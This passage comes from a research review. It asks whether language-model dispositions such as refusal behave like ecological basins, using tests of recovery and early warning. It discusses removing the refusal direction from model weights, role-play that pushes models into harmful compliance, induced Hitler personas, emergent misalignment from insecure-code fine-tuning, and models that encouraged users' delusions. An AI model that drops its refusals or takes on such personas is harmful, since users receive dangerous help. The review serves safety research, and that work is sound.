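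| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A conversation with two deep basins would rarely switch between them, so its eigenvalue would be close to 1. At an eigenvalue of 0.98, for example, a disturbance would take 34 turns to halve. The refusal eigenvalues are well below that, though random labeling errors would make recovery look faster than it is. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 labels by hand and found that 6.5% were wrong. With that many errors, a true eigenvalue above 0.8, or a half-life of more than three turns, could be measured as 0.57.

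### Memory or similar questions?

A more serious problem is that the researchers put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, even if the first refusal doesn't influence the second. Uneven fertilizer raises the same doubt about the Dutch ditches.

This alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose half the conversations are on topics where a model refuses 95% of requests, half are on topics where it refuses 20%, and no answer depends on earlier ones. Counting the transitions across all the conversations gives a = 0.82 and b = 0.76, for an eigenvalue of 0.58, which is almost exactly the figure for refusal.

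When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the refusal eigenvalues fell to 0.09 and 0.04. They interpret this as a loss of carryover in conversations without a coherent topic. But shuffling also breaks up the runs of similar questions, so the simpler explanation predicts the same fall.

The paper's best control keeps the question the same and compares answers to it after different previous answers. For refusal in LLaMA-3.1-8B, this left eigenvalues of 0.17 and 0.05, or half-lives of less than half a turn. These figures come from one model and a selected set of questions, so they aren't fully comparable with the three-model averages. Even here, the previous answers differed partly because the previous questions did. A cleaner experiment would insert either a refusal or a compliant answer after the same earlier question, then ask the same next question in both conversations.

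Earlier text does have some effect on the models' answers. The models always chose the most likely token, so a repeated question should get the same answer unless something in the context changes it. Yet LLaMA sometimes refused and sometimes didn't on between about 8% and 17% of the repeated questions in the refusal datasets. Any feature of the earlier text could have caused this, including its subject or length.

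Simhi and colleagues also describe models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. They measured the angle between a model's average activations when a behavior was present and when it was absent. Behaviors with larger angles persisted more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared even though the angles stayed about the same. A large angle between two internal states evidently isn't enough to keep a model in either one.

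### Pushing a loop and waiting

*Old Habits Die Hard* follows conversations without deliberately disturbing them, while *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* describes experiments that disturb the text. In the main version, GPT-4o-mini adds to a growing transcript of its own output for 30 steps. The experimenter inserts extra text at a chosen step and later compares the run with a matching run that had no insertion. A program does this by turning the last 4,000 characters of each transcript into a vector and sorting the vectors into clusters.

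Two undisturbed twins ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, which is the stochastic floor for this experiment. With only two clusters, a 35% floor would mean about 77% of runs ended in one and 23% in the other. Insertions of up to 400 tokens raised the disagreement between twins to about 67%, or 32 points above the floor. An insertion of about 40 tokens was enough to raise it to 50%, but only about 15 points of that was above the floor.

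The floor resembles a positive result in the ecologists' random-divergence test, because identical copies ended in different places. However, the clustering method, k-means, splits any set of points into however many clusters the user requests, even if the points are evenly spread, so two runs could end on opposite sides of an arbitrary line. The clusters also reflect the content and style of the text, which may have little to do with a disposition such as refusal.

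A run counted as escaped if it changed cluster right after the insertion and was still outside its original cluster at the end. One set of runs kept only the last 12,000 characters of the transcript, which usually removed the inserted text before the final measurement. These runs therefore gave a rough test of whether the change outlasted the text that caused it. After insertions of 400 tokens, about 36% of them had escaped.

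The other set kept the full history, so the inserted text acted as a press for the rest of the run. With insertions of 1,500 tokens, 75–80% of these runs escaped, compared with 36% of the clipped runs. Part of that gap comes from the larger dose, since the clipped runs never received more than 400 tokens. At 400 tokens, about 50% of the full-history runs escaped, so keeping the text in view added roughly 14 points.

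The clipped runs are still not a complete turnover test, because they may end while the context contains text that the model wrote with the insertion in view. Part of the 36% may also be ordinary drift, since some undisturbed runs will leave their original cluster. The 35% floor for disagreement between twins doesn't measure how much of the 36% is drift.

A run that leaves one state does not always settle in the first new one it reaches. Only about 16% of the clipped runs ended in the cluster they had first moved to. With full history, the share was 51% after a 1,500-token push and 32% after a 2,000-token push. Most of this drop disappeared when the experimenter extended the runs from 30 steps to 80, and the rest could have been chance, so it is weak evidence that larger pushes have less lasting effects. The shorter runs had probably ended before the text settled.

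A third kind of loop, which keeps only the model's latest output, comes closer to a true pulse. The experimenter shows the model the inserted text for one step without storing it, so the text can affect later steps only through that step's output. Between 12% and 32% of these runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. When the inserted text replaced the stored output, nearly all runs did, but only because this overwrote the whole state.

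### Drift away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured something closer to a disposition: how far a model is from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They told three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant, and a reply's position along it measures how much the model resembles its default character. This position only roughly predicts harm. The position of a first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model gave harmful replies at the next turn.

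Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

This could mean that the conversations were pushing the models out of a basin, or that each message sets a new resting place and the model quickly moves there, as in the one-well system when h changes. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

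This is plausible, but the latest message also carries information about earlier ones, because people tend to stay on a subject. The simulated users were also reacting to the model's earlier replies. Predicting each position from both the latest message and the previous position would be more informative, because the weight on the previous position would measure carryover, much as the eigenvalue does for refusal.

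In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a criminal, and it consistently answered harmful questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the sampled replies. The researchers call this evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

The model returned even though the instruction to play a criminal was still in the context. But the requests for explanations may have pushed it back, since Lu and colleagues had found that such requests keep a model near the assistant end. A better test would use messages that don't change an undisturbed model's position, and would repeat the experiment over many conversations.

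### A restoring force from outside

Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep models from drifting, called activation capping. At each token, it changes the activations h in several layers according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes.

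The researchers set τ near the average position of the default assistant. With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed conversations in which models had encouraged one user's delusions and another's withdrawal from other people, and the capped models no longer did so.

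Capping is useful as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the assistant has a basin. The cap itself pushes the model back, so even a model with no tendency to return on its own would stay near the assistant end while the cap was on. To find out whether the model returns on its own, the researchers would have to remove the cap, delete the replies written under it, and watch what the model does next.

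### Is a harmful persona hard to leave?

If a conversation has several basins, a model that has taken on a harmful persona should resist attempts to bring it back. *Where is the Mind?* cites Ududec and colleagues for this, but the original study, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, supports a different claim.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. With more facts, its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. They report that counterexamples, in which the answers came from an ordinary AI assistant, slowed the switch to the persona that arose in conversation.

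A persona that came from fine-tuning resisted reversal. GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 such facts and then given counterexamples in its context. After two passes through the training data, the counterexamples restored 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they restored only 14%. The altered weights kept pushing the model towards the persona, so this result doesn't show that a persona produced by a conversation is hard to leave.

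The experiment couldn't have shown a persona sustaining itself through feedback, because the researchers asked each test question in a separate conversation. The model's answers never became context for later ones. A proper test would keep the model's answers in context, let old text drop out, and run a loop test on the share of persona examples among the new messages.

A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* suggests how this feedback could work. The researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim that it was conscious, and altered the stored activations for the model's past replies without changing the text. When they then asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a language model every time, whereas the unaltered version always called itself a ghost in the machine. The persona therefore seems to persist at least partly because the model keeps drawing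 on its earlier replies. This would mean that the model itself sustains the push, but it is unknown whether the push is strong enough to create a second stable state.

### Reverting an agent's self-description

AI agents often have a written memory that carries over between tasks, which gives past behavior another way to persist. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested what happens when someone edits an agent's description of itself and later restores the original. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited description was in place, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent could store these interactions in its memory.

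A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace decisions for how strongly they showed the decisive style.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| original | none | 2.0 |
| edited | none | 7.0 |
| edited | from the edited period | 7.0 |
| restored to original | from the edited period | 5.4 |

Restoring the description removed only 1.6 of the 5 points that the edit had added. Tallam divides the remaining 3.4 points by 5 and calls the result, 0.68, a hysteresis ratio. This is a problem for anyone who expects to repair an agent by restoring one file. But the memory was still in the context, so one source of pressure remained.

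The experiment also lacks a condition with memory but no edit. Users who keep rewarding speed might make any agent more decisive, regardless of its description. Tallam could check this by having the agent deal with the same users under the original description throughout. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect of its own, whereas a score close to 2 would mean that the memory was preserving the edit's effect.

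A second pilot used two other models and replaced the agent's memory with 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared. It measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer to the same task, using vectors that represent meaning. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, which looks like a successful replication.

However, the prepared memory could not contain anything from the edited period. After the reversal, the model received the original description and the 50 items, exactly as it would have if nobody had edited the description. The pilot therefore measured the effect of adding text to the context, and showed that unrelated text is enough to produce a high ratio. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general effect of extra context.

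The pilot also didn't measure a stochastic floor, the distance between separate answers from the same agent. Tallam compared the control answers with themselves, which gives a distance of zero by definition, but two separate answers would usually differ. For GPT-4o-mini, the average distance from the control was 0.196 with the edit and memory, and 0.149 after the reversal, a ratio of 0.76. If two control answers typically differed by 0.10, subtracting that from both distances would lower the ratio to 0.51. Subtracting 0.14 would lower it to 0.16.

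Even a well-controlled version of the first experiment would show only that the agent's history affects its behavior while the old memories remain. To test for a second stable state, researchers would have to restore the description and give the agent ordinary work until new memories replaced the old ones. An agent that had only been relying on its old notes would gradually return to its careful style. One in a second stable state would keep writing memories that sustained the decisive style, even after all the notes from the edited period were gone.

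## Do dispositions recover after their activations are perturbed?

A steering vector adds no text of its own to a conversation, so an experimenter can switch it off without deleting anything. Activations should therefore be a good place to apply a true pulse, a brief perturbation that is then removed, but most experiments so far have used a press, which is sustained.

Adding the vector to the activations at every token and activation capping are both presses, because they continue for as long as the model generates text. Adding the vector at only one token is a pulse, although later tokens still use the activations stored at that token.

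### Correcting course while the push continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated subject at every token. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that often match recognizable concepts. A second model scored the answers out of 100 and looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". The researchers adjusted each vector's strength until first attempts averaged about 30.

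Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses. The restart improved the answer in about half of these, or 3.8% of all steered responses. The four smaller models restarted and improved their answers in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. In one case, the researchers asked how to calculate a probability while steering the model towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave an answer that scored 75 despite an irrelevant mention of optics.

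McKenzie and colleagues use the term "endogenous steering resistance" for a model getting back on topic while the steering vector is still active. A simple restoring force wouldn't produce this. In the two-well system, a press of −0.3 holds x at 0.79 until the press ends, and the one-well system also stays displaced. Something else must help the model recover, and the obvious candidate is the text it has just written.

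The researchers gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers as the start of its own reply. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved it. With steering on throughout, it restarted on the same questions in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help.

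This control is also the closest the study comes to a recovery test, because the perturbation has ended and only the text it produced remains. But the scoring counts only explicit restarts, so it can't distinguish whether the other replies, roughly nine in ten, returned to the topic without restarting or stayed off it. The researchers also tried to score recoveries without explicit restarts, but they abandoned the method because it gave its top-rated responses an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave the same responses 3.3.

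A second control examined why the model stays on topic after a restart. For 447 successful corrections, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered after an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text | 30.4 |
| The model's own corrected text | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from resistance inside the network. It could also simply reflect how they selected the cases. They chose these 447 because the correction had worked, whereas the on-topic passages led to both good and bad continuations. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart, generate several new continuations under steering, and score them all.

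Some more direct evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to these corrections. Setting 26 features to zero lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower it. But about half of the 26 features were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text, so they don't seem to simply signal that the text is off-topic. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) also reports that models can detect some disturbances to their activations.

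The restart rate is a poor measure of a basin's size. The rate peaked slightly below the calibrated steering strength, probably because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering made the text repetitive. It also depends on instructions. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

Staying on topic is also weak evidence about a model's values. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features, such as one for diplomatically rejecting a request, because models struggle to notice them. An answer about cooking clearly doesn't fit a question about closets, but a model that helps with a harmful request is still on topic. A model that is good at noticing it has changed the subject could therefore still be bad at noticing it has stopped refusing. The researchers left steering towards harmful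 content to future work.

### Swapping activations between true and false answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* describes an experiment closer to a pulse. Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 20 sampled completions for each of 61 prompts. On 27 prompts, it gave at least two correct and at least two false completions. For example, it sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon.

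For eight of these prompts, the experimenter paired a correct run with a false one. At the first generated token, the experimenter replaced one run's activation at a single layer with the other run's activation at that layer, then let the model continue on its own. Each layer had 24 trials copying from the correct run into the false one and 24 copying the other way.

Putting a false run's activation into a correct run had the most effect at layer 20, where it led to a false answer in 87.5% of trials. The reverse swap had the most effect at layer 24, where it led to a correct answer in 33.3% of trials. Averaged over all 28 layers, the two rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. The paper concludes that false answers have a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

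The averages are more reliable than the peaks. In two other sets of trials, the layer-20 swap's success rate fell from 87.5% to between 58% and 67%. The reverse swap at that layer succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials across three sets. That spread is nearly as large as the reported rise from 12.5% to 33.3% when the swap lasts four tokens instead of one. The evidence that correction needs a sustained intervention is therefore weak.

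The asymmetry may also come from how often the model is wrong without a swap. New samples from the prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time. In the swap trials, about a sixth of the answers were neither clearly correct nor clearly false. If the same is true without a swap, about 73% of ordinary answers would be false, which is more than the average after a supposedly corrupting swap. The false-answer rate may be lower for runs that started correctly. Swapping activations between two correct runs would measure that rate, but the paper reports this control only for false runs.

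The asymmetry, even if real, could come from either two basins or one. It would fit a tilted two-well system, where at h = −0.3 the upper state is 0.45 from the boundary and the lower one about 1.46. A single well at the false answer would also make pushes towards it last and pushes away from it fade. Showing that correct answers have their own basin would require giving correct runs small pushes and seeing them recover. This experiment always replaced the whole activation, which may also have carried over the identity of the word the other run had just produced.

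### Refusal returns but the edit remains

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the push into the weights of five models. They found a direction d in the activations associated with refusal, then changed each weight matrix W that adds to those activations:

W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW)

With a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d, while a smaller a only shrinks that component. The researchers then trained the edited models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them on example answers from a general dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model scored the edited model's answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

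The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | SFT without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

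SFT restored much of the refusal, but neither kind of training reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights. The models must therefore have come to refuse in some other way, and checking only whether the weights had returned to their earlier values would have missed the recovery.

This may be plain retraining, because about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals. That is a small share, but Zhou and colleagues' LIMA model learned to respond safely to most test prompts with only 13 safety examples. If each of the 1,024 training steps here used 64 examples, the model would have trained on about 65 refusals. Even the unedited copy of SOLAR went from 60 refusals to 79, which also suggests that training on this data increased refusals.

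RLHF trained the models on harmful prompts without showing them refusals. An edited model could learn to refuse only if it happened to refuse and got a better score for it, which would rarely happen. If refusal had a restoring force that worked with any training data, some refusal should have returned here too. But the RLHF runs were shorter and used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods directly.

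They also edited the models to give shorter answers. The SFT data contained little that directly opposed this, and the three Llama models kept the change. But SOLAR's answers went from 127 tokens to 72 after the edit, then back to 128 after SFT. This looks more like recovery than the return of refusal does, but they don't report how SFT alone changed the length of SOLAR's answers.

Researchers could distinguish recovery from retraining by repeating the SFT experiment with different shares of refusals in the data, including none. If refusal returned after training on several unrelated datasets that contained no refusals, retraining on refusals could not explain it. If its return depended on the share of refusals, retraining would be the better explanation. Researchers could also use the same data to train a model that had never learned to refuse, which would show whether the edited models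 regain refusal more easily because they retain some of what they learned before.

### Flat regions inside the network

A push can also fade, or take hold, while the model is computing a single token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer and blended them:

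A + α(B − A)

Janiak and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 to shift an earlier layer's activations from those of one prompt to those of another, and measured how far the final layer's activations moved from those of the first prompt. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped and leveled off again. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. The boundaries between these regions became sharper with more training and in larger models, and untrained models had none. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

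The jump can't come from converting logits to probabilities, because the researchers measured activations before that step. The flat parts suggest that later layers shrink small differences, which is a kind of recovery. But this recovery applies only to the next token, and some of the prompts differed only in their last word, such as "very" or "in", a difference unrelated to any disposition. *Transformer Dynamics* also found that displaced activations tended to return, but it tested this on a single sentence.

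*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether a steering vector's effect lasts after the vector is removed. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the change into a new internal state, its effect on the answer should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 18 to 25. Before then, the change in behavior depended on the vector still being present. The tasks were about words, so refusal might behave differently.

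### What one pulse leaves behind

Two studies seem to disagree about whether steering at a single token matters. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that it had little effect on the model's internal state at the next token, and recommends repeating the intervention. *One Token Can Be Enough* found that, across four models and five tasks, steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering every token.

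Both can be right, because the activations at the last token of the prompt determine the first word of the reply. If a pulse changes that word from "Sure" to "Sorry", the rest of the reply is conditioned on "Sorry", so the effect can persist even if the change in the activations fades. Qi and colleagues' experiments with supplied openings showed how much the first words affect the rest of the reply.

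Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed this process in a small reasoning model that always chose the most likely token. They made tiny random changes to the vectors representing the prompt's tokens and compared the resulting runs. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, and the gap between their activations could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. Someone who stopped measuring before that token might have reported a recovery. But the separation doesn't show that a disposition changed, since two refusals can use entirely different words.

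The gap can also shrink without any attractor. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text. After t tokens, the difference between the activations in the two cases had shrunk roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. The prompt's influence is diluted because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text that the model draws on.

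With α = 0.6, the gap halves each time t grows about 3.2-fold, for instance between tokens 10 and 32 and again between tokens 32 and 101. Near a stable state in the two-well system, a gap instead halves at equal intervals. Untrained networks, which have no trained disposition to return to, also showed dilution, but more slowly. A pulse test therefore has to measure the disposition itself, not just the distance between activations.

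### A pulse test

To run such a test on refusal, researchers could start with a harmless conversation and subtract the refusal direction from the model's activations at a single token. If one token is too brief to lower refusal, they could subtract it for ten tokens and then stop. After each new token, they would copy the run, add the same harmful request to the copy, and record the log-odds that the model refuses. They would then discard the copy so that the measurement doesn't disturb the main run.

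Each perturbed run needs a matching unperturbed run, measured in the same way. Comparing unperturbed runs that differ only in their random seed would show how much results vary by chance, and adding a random vector of the same strength would show whether the effect depends on the vector's direction. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 85% and 95% takes about 140 independent runs per group, far more than the 24 trials per layer in the hallucination study.

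Three versions of the test would show what carries any lasting effect.

| Stored activations from the pulse | Text after the pulse | What could carry a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| kept | the perturbed model's own | stored activations or text |
| recomputed from the text | the perturbed model's own | text |
| kept | copied from the unperturbed twin | stored activations |

The researchers should start with weak pulses and raise the strength until the model stops returning or its text becomes incoherent. The return time would help locate a boundary, because recovery slows near one. In the two-well system with h = 0, x takes 1.3 time units to climb back to 0.9 after a pulse of −0.5, 2.3 after −0.8 and 5.3 after −0.99. In the one-well system, the same pulses give return times of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1.

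If a model doesn't return to refusing after the perturbation, the run needs to continue until all the text in its context has been replaced. The researchers should then briefly push its activations a small way back towards refusal, because only a model in a second basin would go back to complying.

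## Can flickering or slowing down warn that a disposition is about to change?

If developers could tell that a disposition was becoming fragile, they could stop a fine-tuning run before it made a model harmful. Ecologists look for such warnings in slowing recovery from small disturbances and in flickering, which is repeated switching between two states. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model's disposition recovers more slowly before it changes. Several studies report signals that resemble slowing or flickering, but most have simpler explanations.

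### Mixed answers from one model

A flickering system switches between states and tends to stay in each for a while. Flickering can therefore appear only in a sequence where each state develops from the previous one, such as the turns of a conversation or the checkpoints of a training run. If a model refuses a request in 50 of 100 separate attempts, it is not flickering between refusing and complying. Every attempt starts from the same weights and the same prompt, so the answers are independent draws, like coin tosses, and their order carries no information.

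Checkpoints also vary for ordinary reasons. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compared how often two checkpoints of a model solved problems in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Nearly 15% of the problems had clearly different pass rates, and as many got worse as got better, although the training loss was falling steadily. The differences persisted late in training, even at a low learning rate. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also found unstable scores over the last 20% of checkpoints from a model with 13 billion weights.

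Small samples also make the measured rate vary between checkpoints. If a model's true refusal rate stays at 50% and researchers sample 50 answers per checkpoint, about one checkpoint in 30 will score below 36% or above 64%. To count as flickering, a disposition should keep returning to the same two levels and stay at each for several checkpoints.

### A rise in variance without a threshold

A yes-or-no behavior with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance rises about 13-fold, from 0.0196 when the behavior occurs 2% of the time to a peak of 0.25 when it occurs 50% of the time. Any behavior that goes from rare to common passes through this peak, whether or not the change involves a threshold.

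The distortion is larger when researchers compare rates across several training runs. If the runs' log-odds have a small standard deviation s, their rates have a standard deviation of about p(1 − p)s. Their variance is the square of that, so it grows about 160-fold as p rises from 2% to 50%, even if s stays the same.

Measured autocorrelation can also change just because the behavior becomes more or less common. Suppose the true log-odds fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, and researchers estimate the rate from 100 answers at each checkpoint. The measured autocorrelation will be about 0.16 when the rate is near 2% and 0.43 when it is near 50%, because sampling noise is larger relative to the real fluctuation when the behavior is rare. Converting the measured rates to log-odds doesn't remove this noise. Where possible, researchers should calculate log-odds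 directly from the probabilities the model gives to refusing and complying.

### Variance between runs and during learning

Pollanen's sweep of β, the DPO setting, avoids the p(1 − p) problem because its scores come from log-probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. In Mistral-7B, the logic score varied most between seeds at β = 0.006, just below the values where the score turned positive in the main run. The table compares the variance across five seeds at that setting with the variance in another model.

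| Score | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| Format | 0.015 | 0.00001 |
| Resistance to false claims | 0.783 | 0.0003 |

With five seeds each, two equally variable models would rarely differ in measured variability by more than about tenfold. The differences here range from 27-fold to more than 2,000-fold, so Mistral's results probably depend more on chance. But a difference between two models doesn't show that either one is near a threshold. The peak within Mistral is more relevant, but it is uncertain because each setting has only five seeds, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate.

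Pollanen also ran each seed separately and scored it only at the end, so the experiment measured neither recovery nor autocorrelation. A large spread between runs could come from two basins or from a single state that is very sensitive to small differences in training.

Pollanen also measured "roughness", the average change in the DPO preference margin from one training step to the next. Roughness fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009, which Pollanen treats as a sign of a boundary. But the final margin also fell by 32%, from 7.3 to 5.0, so most of the drop in roughness may reflect the smaller scale of the margin.

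Emergent misalignment varies between seeds too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. In three of the models, only one seed became significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences from the secure-code copy were 0.99 and 2.06 on a ten-point scale. Two runs can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance cutoff without being in different states, and two seeds are too few to measure variance.

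Other researchers have found a peak in variance while a model learns to solve a problem. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk from a question to an answer in a toy network. When the network learned a problem, its accuracy rose sharply and the variance of its path lengths peaked. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar peak in response length for a single problem. Both papers compare the peak to the one in the specific heat of liquid helium as it becomes a superfluid.

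Hu and colleagues also give the more ordinary explanation that failing and successful paths coexist halfway through learning. If successful paths took 10 steps and failed ones 40, this mixture alone would add 900p(1 − p) to the variance, where p is the success rate. That is about 18 at a success rate of 2% and 225 at 50%. The peak coincided with the gain in accuracy, so it gave no advance warning. Neither paper's peak measures recovery time.

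### Symptoms that appear early

Another kind of warning is a milder problem that appears before a serious one. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and math data. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had another model score the answers for hallucination and malice.

With the misaligned medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led malice by 18–22 checkpoints (36–44 steps), but their onset times give a lead of only 12–14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. In math, hallucination rose above 60 out of 100 while malice stayed near zero, so taking the rise in hallucination as a warning of malice would have been a false alarm. Both scores stayed near zero in the runs on normal data.

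Hallucination rises before malicious behavior here, but this may only mean that models learn to give wrong answers faster than they learn to be malicious. The early rise doesn't show how quickly either behavior would recover from a small push.

Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Stopping training there is a sensible precaution, but misalignment may have begun earlier, because the significance test would miss a small rise. The timing was also unpredictable, with that checkpoint ranging from step 8 to step 36 of 40 and falling at steps 24 and 12 for two seeds of the same model, Qwen3-235B. Only 7 of the 24 combinations of model and seed became misaligned at all, so nearly finishing the task would be a poor warning of misalignment.

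Internal measurements can detect changes that sampled answers miss. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to toxic characters became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect, sometimes before their tests detected misaligned behavior. In *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a model was trained on data containing 10% bad medical advice. Its activations shifted 45% as far as they did with bad advice alone, but behavioral tests didn't detect the change.

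Both results compare separately trained models rather than following one model as it approaches a change. They show that activations reveal a small amount of bad training data, which is useful, but they don't show that the aligned state has become less stable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that bad data begins to affect the relevant directions at the first training step. Such an early signal can show where training is heading, but not how close the model is to a threshold.

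Any fine-tuning may trigger such a warning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tracked a robustness score based on a moral questionnaire that two Qwen models answered while playing assigned personas. The score fell by 38–47% after training on harmful data, but also by 26% after training on good medical advice. Without the comparison to good advice, the whole drop after harmful training would have looked like a sign of misalignment.

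### Switching regimes and slow text

Reasoning does form a sequence, so it could in principle flicker. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, inserted misinformation into about 3,000 chains of reasoning from two models. Each chain was around 50 sentences long. After each sentence they scored the model's belief in the false claim from 0 to 1, and the scores clustered near the two ends. A statistical model that switches between three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B.

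This is good evidence that beliefs can shift sharply, but it isn't evidence of flickering, because most chains either stayed factual or switched to the false belief. The inserted text also stayed in the context, so it acted as a sustained disturbance (a press). The statistical model can't detect slowing either, because it gives each regime one fixed rule for how the state moves. Carson and Reisizadeh checked that their simulations had realistic autocorrelation, but not whether autocorrelation rises before a switch.

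*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) looked for a rise in variance before personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions between people. It measured how much the speakers' emotional divergence varied over a window of five turns. Just before an attack, this variance was clearly higher than in other discussions (p = 0.001). With the window moved back one turn, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.028) and did not survive a correction for multiple tests. The variance of toxicity was lower than usual two and three turns earlier. Even if a chatbot behaved the same way, such a signal would leave almost no time to act.

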